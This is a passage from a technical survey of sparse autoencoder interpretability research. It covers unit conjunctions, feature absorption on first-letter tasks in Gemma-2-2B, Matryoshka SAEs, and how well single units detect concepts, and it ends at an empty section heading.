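Every unit added to a conjunction can remove false positives, but it can also remove true positives. Which effect wins depends on how broad the units are. Suppose a concept makes up a share p of the data. Each unit is active on a share r of the concept and a share f of everything else, and the units make their errors independently. A conjunction of N units then has

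F1 = 2p rᴺ / (p + p rᴺ + (1 − p) fᴺ).

The table shows the result for a concept that makes up 10% of the data.

| Units | 1 unit | 2 units | 4 units | 10 units | 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: r = 0.6, f = 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Medium: r = 0.95, f = 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Broad: r = 0.99, f = 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Narrow units have few false positives to remove, so combining them mostly loses parts of the concept. Combining medium units improves the result until most false positives are gone, and then adding more mostly loses parts of the concept. Combining broad units improves the result slowly because each one excludes so little.

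Zhang and colleagues found the same three patterns in their trained SAEs. F1 typically fell with each added unit in very sparse SAEs, rose and then fell at intermediate sparsity, and rose slowly in dense ones. The tests stopped at 20 units, so they could have missed a later decline in the dense SAEs. For the broad units in the table, F1 would peak at about 24 units and then fall.

The errors of real units are not independent. Combining two units removes fewer false positives than the formula predicts if they are active on the same wrong inputs, and lowers recall less than predicted if they miss the same parts of the concept. Dense SAEs often have many broad units that are active together, which is one reason they may need large conjunctions.

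If narrow units each cover a different part of the tench class, an "or" rule might match the class well, while requiring all of them at once would match almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues' scores for sparse SAEs therefore understate what a reader could learn from the units.

### How sparsity and width matter

The number of units in the conjunction with the best F1 rose with L0. Among SAEs with the same expansion factor, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.76–0.82, where 1 would mean that the number always rose with L0. This is expected from the table, because units in an SAE with a high L0 are active on more inputs and so tend to be broader.

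The gain from combining units also grew with L0, but a large gain doesn't mean a high final F1. The broad units in the table gain 0.63 between one unit and 20, while the narrow ones gain nothing. Yet a single narrow unit scores 0.71, and a conjunction of broad units beats that only after more than ten units have been added. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the final F1 of single units and conjunctions as well as the gain.

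Width mattered less, and mainly for ReLU SAEs. At a similar L0, wider ReLU SAEs tended to need fewer units. The correlation between width and the number of units needed averaged −0.68 on Imagenette and −0.40 on Yelp, though the Yelp correlation varied so much between ratings (standard deviation 0.70) that the average is a poor guide to any one rating. One explanation is that at the same L0, a wider SAE has a smaller share of its units active. An L0 of 100 is 5% of 2,000 units but 0.1% of 100,000, so the average unit in the larger SAE is active on far fewer inputs. Zhang and colleagues suggest reporting this share alongside L0.

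Among Top-K SAEs, differences in L0 accounted for 75–81% of the variation in the best number of units, and differences in width accounted for essentially none. The counting theorem shows that a larger SAE can in principle pick out more concepts, but here extra width alone did little to change how many units a class needed.

### A class left out of training

In another test, Zhang and colleagues removed all tench photographs from the SAE training data. They then used labelled tench photographs to look for units that matched the class. They did not change DINOv3, so its activations still separated tench from the other classes.

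| SAE | Tench included in training | Tench left out |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.98 (one unit) | 0.80 (best combination) |
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |

The ReLU score of 0.74 combines a precision of 0.94 with a recall of 0.61. Nearly everything that activated the chosen units was tench, but those units missed about two-fifths of the class. Evidently, units trained on other classes can have boundaries that enclose part of a new class. Leaving out tench changed the error for the other nine classes by only −0.009 to +0.012.

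The drop from 0.98 to 0.80 suggests that the single Top-K unit was precise partly because the SAE was trained on tench. It also means that a good combination for a concept is no evidence that the SAE was trained on that concept. Zhang and colleagues see a possible use in discovering new concepts, but they ranked the units by F1, which they could compute only because they already had labelled examples of tench.

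Tench is also a favourable case because it was the easiest Imagenette class to separate with a flat boundary, with an error of about 1 in 100,000 on the fitted data. The researchers left out no other class, so it is unclear how well a harder class would do when left out.

### Inputs that belong to no class

The researchers also tested how the chosen units behaved in the empty space around the data. For images and sentences, they generated artificial activation vectors with realistic lengths and angles to the data's average, but otherwise random directions. They kept only vectors outside the convex hull of the real ones.

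When these artificial vectors made up 20% of the data used for selection and testing, only 2.2% of them fell inside the selected regions on Imagenette and 0.6% on Yelp. But units that exclude more of the empty space can also exclude more of the class. As the artificial vectors got more weight, the error on real images rose from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU and from 0.019 to 0.049 for Top-K.

Zhang and colleagues warn that random directions in a high-dimensional space may be easy to exclude. A photograph of a carp would be a much harder test for a tench unit than a random vector, because the model's activations for carp are probably close to those for tench.

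On Yelp, the error on real sentences rose only from 0.170 to 0.178, but both errors are high. A unit that was never active would miss every sentence with a given rating, so its error would average 0.2 over the five ratings. If the reported error is also an average over the ratings, the selected units did only slightly better than that. On Imagenette, a unit that was never active would have an average error of 0.1, so the Top-K error of 0.019 is a clear improvement.

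### How typical the best scores are

The counts of 13 and 12 classes out of 15 use the best result for each class across dozens of SAEs. For each class counted, at least one SAE had a good unit, which is relevant to whether such a unit can exist. But a researcher normally wants to read many concepts from a single SAE, and the best setting for tench may be a poor one for chain saw.

Another measurement by Zhang and colleagues better reflects the typical case. For each SAE and class, they found all the units active on at least 70% of the class and picked the one active on the fewest inputs. They then checked whether this unit was also active on at least 70% of any other class. They recorded a class as having no usable unit if no unit was active on at least 70% of it, or if the unit they picked was active on more than half of all inputs.

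| Dataset and SAE | Smallest unit covers this class and no other | No usable unit |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, Top-K | 26% | 49% |
| Imagenette, ReLU | 22% | 39% |
| Yelp, Top-K | 10% | 38% |
| Yelp, ReLU | 16% | 56% |

In most of the remaining cases, the unit also covered at least one other class. Even the units counted in the middle column do not necessarily isolate their class, because a unit could qualify while missing 30% of that class and being active on half of another.

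These percentages probably understate how well a carefully chosen SAE would do, because they include extreme settings such as a K of 2 or, on Yelp, 15,000, but the best scores overstate it, because they come from searching every SAE using the labels. That search found a Top-K unit that nearly isolated tench, a distinctive class. In a typical SAE from the same sweep, about half of the Imagenette classes had no usable Top-K unit.

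## Tests on first letters in a language model

Scores in the tests on photographs and reviews were hard to interpret because some labels were too easy to match and others were unreliable. The first letter of a word is a better label because nobody disputes which words start with s, for example, and those words have little else in common, so a unit is unlikely to match them by responding to some easier property.

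### The task

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Gemma-2-2B prompts with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by the same sentence about a new word with the letter missing. Each word was a single token, so it had a single activation vector. They recorded the vector at the new word and looked at which SAE units were active.

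First-letter concepts also let researchers test one concept inside another without ambiguity about which tokens belong to each. For example, every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s".

Zhang and colleagues used the same task in the revised version of their paper. They took the 168,964 tokens in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with an optional leading space, and recorded the activations after layer 12. To check that these activations encode a token's first letter, they fitted a linear probe, a classifier with one flat boundary per letter, on 80% of the tokens. The probe correctly identified the first letter of 95.8% of the remaining tokens.

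A ReLU unit could have any one of the probe's 26 boundaries. Such units would not score exactly 95.8%, because a probe of this kind picks the highest of 26 scores, while a ReLU unit has only its own. But the probe's accuracy means that if no unit matches a letter, missing information is not the reason.

### A unit that skips "short"

Chanin and colleagues examined an SAE with a unit that seems to stand for "starts with s", with an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt, the unit was active on every s word except "short". A unit that responds to variants of that word, such as "short" and "SHORT", was active there instead.

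The direction of the "short" unit overlaps slightly with the probe's direction for s, with a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the general s unit's. But the "short" unit was about five times as active on this word as the general unit normally is on others, so it added about as much of the s direction to the reconstruction as the general unit normally does.

The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much this hurt the model's ability to name the letter. For "short", zeroing the "short" unit had a far larger effect than zeroing any other. When they removed the s component from that unit's direction before setting the unit to zero, the effect was no longer significant. The "short" unit therefore carried the information that the word starts with s, while the general s unit failed to activate on it. They named this failure absorption.

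### Why sparsity rewards the gap

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption using four features at right angles to each other, so the features did not interfere. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four units recovered all of them. When one of the rarer features occurred only alongside the common one, the common feature's unit did not activate on inputs that contained both, and the rarer feature's unit had a direction that combined the two features.

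A short calculation shows why training favors absorption. Let g be the common feature and s the rarer one, each with strength 1, and let every unit's direction have length 1. Under absorption, the specific unit points halfway between g and s, so it needs an activation of √2 (about 1.41) to produce g + s.

| When both features are present | One unit per feature | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of the general unit | 1 | 0 |
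| Activation of the specific unit | 1 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L1 penalty | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The two solutions behave identically when g is present alone. Both reconstruct everything perfectly, but absorption has a lower penalty. A Top-K SAE has no penalty, but absorption frees one of its K places for another unit that can reduce the error. This saving depends on s occurring only with g. If s also occurred alone, a unit pointing halfway between s and g would reconstruct it badly.

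A ReLU unit with weights g and a bias of −0.5 would isolate the common feature in this example. The failure therefore comes entirely from training, not from the concept's shape or superposition.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, extend this kind of accounting to families of concepts, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear". In their model, each specific concept is the family's shared direction plus a part of its own with length α, and each active unit costs λ. If k members of the family are present, using k specific units costs λk and leaves no error. Using only the general unit costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The general unit alone is cheaper when

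λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two members and 0.31 for five. *HiPACE* calls this collapse of the family into the general unit absorption, but it is the reverse of what happened to "short". The formula has no threshold for k = 1, which is the case for a single token because it is only one member of the s family. The loss is then λ with the specific unit alone and λ + α² with the general unit alone, so the specific unit always gives the lower loss.

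### Measuring absorption

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first chose the units that represent each letter. Some letters have more than one. In one SAE, for example, separate units respond to capital L and lowercase l. They consider this feature splitting fairly harmless because the pieces are easy to recognise. They then collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's units. They counted a token as absorbed if one other unit contributed clearly more than the rest to naming the letter, and if that unit's direction contained some of the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classified correctly.

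This count is conservative because it ignores cases where the general unit is only weakly active or several units share the absorption. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has copied the letter to a later position in the prompt. Even so, the researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests released with more than 200 SAEs, adapted the measure to cover partial and shared absorption and to work at every layer.

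### Looking for a unit that matches a letter

Absorption concerns only the tokens that a unit misses. Zhang and colleagues tested more broadly whether any unit matches a letter, using 36 of the SAEs from *SAEBench*. Half were ReLU and half were Top-K. Each type came in three sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 units), with six levels of sparsity at each size.

For each letter, the researchers found the units active on at least 70% of tokens starting with that letter, then picked the one active on the fewest tokens overall. They counted it as a match if at least 70% of the tokens that activated it started with the letter. This standard is lenient, since a unit could pass with an F1 of only 0.7.

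Of the 936 combinations of an SAE and a letter, 5% had a match (9% for Top-K and 2% for ReLU). The matches were mainly for b, h, f, g and a. No unit in any SAE matched a letter exactly.

The result could have come from how they chose the unit, so they repeated the test with whichever unit had the best F1 for the letter. This gave the same unit in 63% of cases and matches in 5%. Where the two methods disagreed, the unit with the best F1 covered only a small part of the letter or was barely related to it.

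In most failures (55% of all cases), the chosen unit covered the letter and no other letter but was also active on many extra tokens. Typically, it was active on 97% of the tokens that start with the letter, but the total number of tokens it was active on was 2.7 times the number that start with the letter, which implies a precision of about 0.36.

The extra tokens followed a pattern. Depending on the letter, the chosen unit was active on 25–90% of tokens with that letter in second place, but on only 3–27% of tokens with it in neither first nor second place. Zhang and colleagues describe the unit's concept as roughly "the letter near the start". This description is loose, because their examples for b include "getBean" and "listBox", where the b begins a second word inside the token. A unit like this doesn't isolate "starts with b", whether it is wrong or represents a different concept.

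Most of the tokens these units missed were not English. The unit for b, for example, missed Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-". The model seems to represent the first letter of such words weakly. When the unit covered the letter plus extra tokens, the probe typically classified 97% of the tokens inside the unit's region correctly, but only 36% of the tokens the unit missed. Even a perfectly trained unit would have had little information about the first letter of these missed tokens.

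### Prefixes that leave their letter

If the units were nested like the prefixes, the unit chosen for "st" would be active on a subset of the tokens that activate the unit for "s". Zhang and colleagues checked 1,614 nested pairs of concepts in each SAE, mostly prefixes such as these. The narrower concept's unit was active on a subset of the broader one's tokens in only 0.8% of pairs. In 39%, both concepts had essentially the same unit, so the SAE didn't distinguish them at this level. In 30%, the broader concept had no usable unit, and in 29%, the narrower concept's unit was active mostly on tokens that didn't activate the broader one's.

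The prefix "tw" shows how the last case arises. In one SAE, about 83% of the tokens that activate the unit for w do so because they contain a w somewhere. This unit covers most tokens that start with "tw" and is active on fewer tokens than the unit for t, so it becomes the chosen unit for "tw", even though only 6% of its tokens activate the unit for t. As a control, the researchers replaced each prefix with an equally large random set of tokens starting with the same letter. The chosen unit then lay outside the letter's unit in 1.4% of cases, against 27% for real prefixes, so searching for the smallest unit does not by itself explain the result.

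Conjunctions of units match some of these concepts better than single units do. In four of the five SAEs that the researchers examined closely, the conjunction of a letter's general unit and a unit for a leading space matched "starts with this letter and has a leading space" with an F1 of 0.53–0.71, compared with 0.31–0.47 for the best single unit. Conjunctions added little when the concept was only the first letter.

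### How L0 changes the failure

Three of those five SAEs are Top-K SAEs that have about 65,000 units each and differ only in K. For each letter, the general unit in the table is the one whose weights align best with the probe's. A specific unit is any other unit with at least half of its tokens starting with that letter, excluding units the researchers grouped with the general unit. The figures are averages over the 26 letters.

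| | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the letter's tokens on which only specific units are active | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Chance that the general unit is active when a specific one is | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Number of letters on which the general unit is active for at least half the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| Precision of the general unit | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| F1 of the general unit | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
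| F1 after combining it with up to four more units | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

At an L0 of 40, the main problem is absorption. Most general units are active on less than half of the tokens that start with their letter, and specific units are active on much of the rest. At 160, the tokens that activate the specific units mostly activate the general unit too, which is the desired nesting, but more than half of the tokens that activate the general unit start with another letter. At 640, the general unit is active on most tokens for each of about nine first letters, so it is polysemantic.

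Combining units can remove false positives but can't restore missed tokens, so it has almost no effect at 40. At 640 there are many false positives to remove, but F1 still reaches only 0.30.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the three failures as one relation between a general and a specific concept, seen at three levels of sparsity. The trend fits that interpretation, but the three SAEs were trained separately, so no single pair of units was observed at all three levels. Chanin and colleagues saw the same trend in Gemma Scope, whose SAEs use JumpReLU. Low L0 went with high precision and low recall, and high L0 with the reverse. First-letter units had their best F1 at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, though no SAE did as well as the probe. Those values are well below the L0 of roughly 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later estimated for Gemma-2-2B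 from the overlap between units, so the best L0 for first letters may not be the best for other concepts.

Width also matters. The smallest Top-K SAE, with about 4,000 units and an L0 of 40, had an average F1 of 0.68, the highest of the five. The 65,000-unit SAE at an L0 of 640 had an F1 of 0.19, although both SAEs activate about 1% of their units on each token. The share of active units, which Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting, therefore doesn't determine F1 either.

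An SAE can have a low absorption rate because it represents first letters poorly. Averaged over letters, the rate reached 22–32% in the widest Top-K SAEs at an L0 of 20–40, but it did not exceed 7.8% in any ReLU SAE. In the sparsest ReLU SAEs, the letter's units were active on only 9–70% of its tokens, and no other unit represented the letter on the tokens they missed, so these misses did not count as absorption.

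### How a general unit goes silent

Top-K and ReLU units miss tokens in different ways. As the measurements of rank interference showed, a Top-K general unit that is silent while a specific unit is active usually has a positive score, but other units outrank it. A ReLU unit is silent only if its own weights and bias give the token a score of zero or less. In the example with features g and s, the ReLU general unit needs weights of g − s, which give a score of 0 when both features are present. A Top-K general unit can keep the plain weights g. When both features are present, it scores 1 and the specific unit scores 1.41, so with K = 1 only the specific unit is active, and the general unit's weights alone don't show the gap.

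### The units that take over

Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which includes the other, although the example of "short" suggests that a sub-concept takes over from the concept that contains it. They examined 7,067 units that had absorbed a letter on at least three tokens. For 99.99% of these units, neither the unit nor the letter's general unit contained at least 70% of the other's tokens.

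That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because complete absorption by a true sub-concept would also produce it. In the example with g and s, s never occurs without g, yet the two units are never active together, so they are incomparable. Better evidence is that about half of the tokens that activate the absorbing units don't start with the letter.

The main case comes from the 4,000-unit Top-K SAE with an L0 of 40. Its unit for s is one of the few that pass the matching test, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.77. The unit misses 682 test tokens that start with s, and 486 of these count as absorbed. A single other unit accounts for 306 of the absorbed tokens, including "stasis" and "stal". But this unit responds to "st" anywhere in a token, as in "RestController" and "isStatic", and only 56% of the tokens it responds to start with s. When a token both starts with s and contains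 "st", the SAE uses the unit for "st".

Most absorbing units stand for a word or its stem, often with translations. One responds to "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause", which don't all start with the same letter. "Short" and its variants are a subset of the words that start with s, so sub-concepts can absorb a letter, but this is evidently not the usual case.

Absorption is also spread across many units. In the 65,000-unit Top-K SAE with an L0 of 40, each letter has about 79 absorbing units, and it takes 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Repairing the general unit with an "or" rule would mean finding dozens of units for each letter, many of which would also activate on words that start with other letters.

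Absorption also explains only part of what the chosen units miss. Across the 36 SAEs, other units had absorbed 19% of the tokens that a letter's chosen unit missed. Even among the 84 Indonesian "ber-" verbs that the probe classified correctly and the general unit missed, only 1 was absorbed.

### Training the general units first

Absorption lowers the loss of a standard SAE because the general units never have to reconstruct the input on their own. The Matryoshka SAE, which did best on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, adds that requirement by training one SAE as a series of nested ones (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*). In the paper's SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the first 2,048 units had to reconstruct the input without the others, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss is the sum of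 the errors at the five levels.

Suppose that in the example with g and s, the inner level contains the general unit but not the specific one. When both features are present, the inner level's error is 1 if the general unit is active, because only s is missing, and 2 if it is inactive. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the inner level's error, which outweighs the reduction in the penalty unless λ is large.

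Bussmann and colleagues compared their Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK, a version of Top-K that fixes the average number of active units across a batch but lets the number vary between inputs. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one unit per letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption of the seven types they compared.

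The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations than BatchTopK (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. At higher L0 values, the language model predicted text about equally well from either reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the Matryoshka design doesn't guarantee the same useful features in every training run or at every level of sparsity.

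A less obvious drawback is that the inner levels are small SAEs, which are the most prone to feature hedging. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues tested this with one general feature, three specific features that each accompany it 15% of the time, and an inner level of a single unit. They started training from the correct solution to see whether the loss would pull the SAE away from it. The earlier hedging calculation suggests that it would, because the inner level, taken alone and without biases, has its lowest error when the general unit tilts about 16 degrees towards the specific features. The outer level pulls the other way, so the researchers experimented with how much weight to give each level's loss.

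Absorption can also be reduced without an explicit hierarchy. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty meant to make an SAE use its units consistently across samples. On Gemma-2-2B with K = 100, this lowered the absorption rate of a BatchTopK SAE from 0.199 to 0.059 and slightly improved its fidelity and interpretability scores. Doubling the penalty's strength lowered the rate to 0.043, but both scores fell slightly below the original SAE's. The baseline rate of 0.199 is far below the 0.49 that Bussmann and colleagues measured at a lower L0, so absorption rates are best compared within a single study.

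Other designs build the hierarchy into the SAE. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the first-letter task to measure absorption and splitting. It counts a unit as representing a letter if the unit's F1 is above 0.4, a much lower threshold than in the 36-SAE study. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes the matching-pursuit SAE and compares it with Matryoshka SAEs on synthetic hierarchies. Matching-pursuit SAEs matched the true features poorly on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark.

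These absorption rates don't show that a unit isolates its letter. The measure counts the tokens that a unit misses but not those on which it fires wrongly, so a unit that fires whenever the letter is near the start of a token could have a rate of 0%. In the 36-SAE study, every Top-K SAE with an L0 of 160 or more had an absorption rate of at most 2.4%, but the general units in the widest SAE with an L0 of 160 had a precision of only 0.42. The study included no Matryoshka SAEs, so it is unknown how many letters they would match under its 70% criterion.

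### Beyond spelling

The sparsity argument extends beyond letters to any feature that occurs only with another, and many ordinary concepts fit that description. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 units had one that was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 units, the corresponding unit was not active on "Lily", which had its own unit. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 units had a unit for "Lily" and a general unit for female words that was also active on "Lily".

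Zhang and colleagues also tested 16 word lists, such as weekdays, months and colours, some of which they grouped under broader concepts such as "time". The unit for a list lay mostly outside the unit for its group in 60% of cases, compared with 13% for random subsets of the group. It lay inside in 12% of cases, far more often than for prefixes. The units therefore fit the human hierarchy somewhat better for meaning than for spelling, but still poorly.

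*HiPACE* looked for its predicted pattern in SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160m, using families of nouns from the dictionary database WordNet. In families not used to design the test, the balance between general and specific directions followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at the two layers tested. Randomly assembled families did not show this order. The result supports the idea that sparsity shapes how SAEs represent families of meanings, but it concerns the units' directions, not the inputs that activate them. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues developed this measure only after the one they had originally registered turned out to depend mostly on family size. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a more direct approach, extending the absorption measure itself from letters to families of concepts.

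The exact percentages are less likely to carry over to other concepts. A first letter is an unusual concept because thousands of otherwise unrelated tokens share it, and in most text it matters little for predicting the next token. It matters in these tests because the prompts ask for it. A concept that the model uses constantly might get a unit that isolates it better, or it might have more specific cases that could absorb it.

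The 36-SAE study also counts every token in the vocabulary once. A rare fragment of an Indonesian verb counts as much as "said", so a unit that misses mostly rare tokens would score better on ordinary text. The researchers acknowledge that their task shows only features of isolated words. They also set the 70% threshold by hand and added the test of second letters after seeing the first results. Karvonen and colleagues treat absorption as a diagnostic, not a practical task. Chanin (2026) similarly left it out of the audit of *SAEBench* measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* because it is meant to detect one specific failure, not to rank SAEs by overall quality.

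## Single units as concept detectors in language models

People are more likely to use an SAE to find a language, a topic, a profession or a sentiment than to find words by their first letter. Researchers usually test units for these concepts with measures less strict than isolation, so a unit can score well and still be active on much unrelated text.

### The Arabic-script unit

The unit for Arabic script that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 is an early and unusually thorough case. Arabic script is easy to check for because its characters occupy fixed ranges in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. The researchers scored each piece of text by

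log(P(text | Arabic script) / P(text)),

which is positive when the text is more typical of Arabic script than of the training data as a whole.

The unit's overall specificity, or precision, is 81%, which is high for Arabic script because it makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens. These numbers imply that the unit is active on at most one in about 3,300 non-Arabic tokens. About a fifth of its activations are still wrong, because non-Arabic tokens outnumber Arabic ones by about 770 to 1.

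For sensitivity, their word for recall, they mainly reported the correlation between the unit's activation and the Arabic-script score, which was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. If both were simple on-or-off signals, this and the precision of 0.81 would imply a recall of about 0.68. That estimate is rough because the correlation also reflects how strongly the unit is active. Some of the misses are systematic, because many Arabic characters take up two tokens and the unit is typically active only on the last one. Another unit covers the first.

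Superposition would help explain why the unit's strong activations matched the concept so much more reliably than its weak ones. Interference can weakly activate the unit on unrelated text, and there is so much of that text that even rare false activations can outnumber weak but correct ones. Interference would be much less likely to cause a strong activation. Some apparent errors may also come from the test. For a similar unit that responds to DNA sequences, the scoring rule missed sequences containing spaces or punctuation, so it counted some correct activations as wrong.

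Bricken and colleagues care most about the strong activations because these have the largest effect on what the model predicts. Setting the Arabic unit to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. They acknowledge that they picked Arabic and a few other concepts because a simple rule could check for them. No such rule exists for most concepts, such as text about fantasy games.

### Ranking, accuracy and isolation

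When no simple rule can identify the texts that contain a concept, researchers need labelled texts, and they usually report one of two measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Accuracy is the share of texts that a detector classifies correctly, normally with a cutoff chosen using labelled examples.

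Neither measure tests whether a unit isolates a concept. Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of texts, and a unit's activation is between 5 and 10 on all of them, but also between 0 and 1 on 10% of the other texts.

| Measure | Score of this unit |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 |
| Accuracy with a fitted cutoff | 100% |
| Accuracy on equal numbers of both kinds of text, counting any activation | 95% |
| Precision on ordinary text, counting any activation | 9% |
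| F1 on ordinary text, counting any activation | 0.17 |

The unit ranks every text about the concept above every other text, yet 91% of the texts that activate it are unrelated to the concept. This share is high mainly because the concept is rare, and a test set with equal numbers of related and unrelated texts doesn't reveal the problem.

AUROC can also make a unit look worse than it is. If a unit is active on 60% of the concept's texts and on nothing else, its AUROC is 0.8, because the unit gives the other 40% the same score as unrelated texts, zero. A linear classifier assigns a different score to nearly every text, so it doesn't have this problem.

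### Choosing a unit by its label or by examples

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE units with other concept detectors on two sizes of Gemma 2. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope units, so every concept had a unit that was supposed to represent it. A language model then wrote texts that expressed each concept. The test texts also included difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense. For a label about river banks, one might mention a bank that lends money.

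They chose the SAE unit in two ways: by taking the unit that the label belonged to, and by taking the unit that best ranked 144 labelled texts, half of which expressed the concept. The table gives the average AUROC on separate test texts, along with three simple baselines that used the same 144 texts.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
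| SAE unit chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE unit chosen by its label | 0.695 |

Difference in means is the simplest way to find a direction for a concept. It takes the average activation vector of texts with the concept and subtracts the average of texts without it. The method then scores a new text by how far its activation vector extends along this difference.

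Both SAE rows use the same SAEs, so the gap of 0.22 between them comes entirely from the choice of unit. The SAEs usually contained a unit that ranked the texts well, but it was often not the one with the matching label, so someone who searched the published labels for a concept would often pick a poor detector. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, because automatically written labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss broader themes.

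Other evidence also suggests that the labels are part of the problem. In the sensitivity test by Tian, Tian and Hu, nearly all units were active on more than half of the new passages that imitated their activating examples. The AxBench texts, by contrast, followed only the written label. Units may therefore respond fairly reliably to text similar to their activating examples, even when a short label describes that text badly. The comparison is loose because the two tests measured different things.

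The score of 0.917 is only slightly higher than the 0.914 achieved by a classifier that counted words and had no access to the language model's activations. Wu and colleagues attribute the classifier's high score to statistical quirks in machine-written text, so the test may require little more than recognising typical words. The labelled texts used to identify the best unit were also enough to build a slightly better detector from scratch.

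To imitate ordinary text, where most concepts are rare, they added 3,600 texts without the concept, so that about 1% of the texts expressed it. They measured each detector's F1 at the cutoff that maximised it, so counting every activation above zero could not have given a higher F1. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, and the SAEs still did poorly.

Detecting a concept is also different from steering, which means changing the activations so that the model writes about the concept. In AxBench, units chosen using labelled texts were much better at detection than units chosen by their own labels, but slightly worse at steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering after all, and its experiments include concepts from Stack Exchange forums. That result, even if it holds, doesn't show how precisely a unit detects a concept.

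### One-unit probing

Sparse probing tests how well a classifier can recognise a concept from a few SAE units, and the strictest version allows only one. *SAEBench*, by Karvonen and colleagues, includes this test with 35 yes-or-no tasks on concepts such as a text's language, the profession of the person it describes, a news article's topic and a product review's sentiment. They averaged each unit's activation over the tokens of a text, picked the unit whose average differed most between texts with and without the concept, and fitted a cutoff on 4,000 labelled texts. The score is the accuracy on 1,000 new texts.

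Every SAE clearly beat single entries of the activation vector, which reached 0.65 under the same procedure at the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs' scores fell in a narrow range, with little difference between types. Among the SAEs with 65,000 units, ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 scored best, although ReLU SAEs did worst on several of the suite's other tests. Units in such dense SAEs tend to be broad, and a fitted cutoff can exclude their weak activations.

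The tasks also don't require a sophisticated model. Karvonen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the full activation vectors of a smaller model, Pythia-1B, and reached 94% accuracy, compared with 84% for an untrained copy with random weights. An untrained network's activations still depend on which words are in the text, and that seems to be enough for much of the task.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 yes-or-no datasets and probed Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. Their main finding was that average performance fell slightly when they added classifiers using 16 or 128 SAE units to a set of standard methods and chose the best method for each dataset on held-out examples. They also examined single units from an SAE with about 131,000 units and an L0 of 114, and these cases show that two units can score well in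 very different ways.

| Concept | AUROC of one unit | What the unit responds to |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase "living room" | 0.99 | Mentions of living rooms |
| The country Italy | 0.989 | Italian subjects, though its automatic label says names of researchers |
| Text written by an AI | 0.82 | Mostly full stops and other punctuation |
| Headlines from Barack Obama's presidency | 0.782 | Strings of numbers |

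The "living room" unit comes closest to a clean detector, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test texts into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The unit was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

The punctuation unit could tell AI-written texts from human ones because, in that dataset, the AI texts happened to end more often with a full stop and the human texts with a space. It would be useless for this on other text. In another dataset, the best unit for recognising male historical figures was one that responds to references to women. The classifier could use the unit's inactivity as evidence that a person was male, so a high score in this kind of test doesn't even guarantee that the unit is active on the concept.

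Errors in the labels can also lower a score. One unit from a larger SAE seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76 on a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of the dataset. Where the vote and the label differed, the unit matched the vote more often than an ordinary linear classifier did.

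### How far the scores can be trusted

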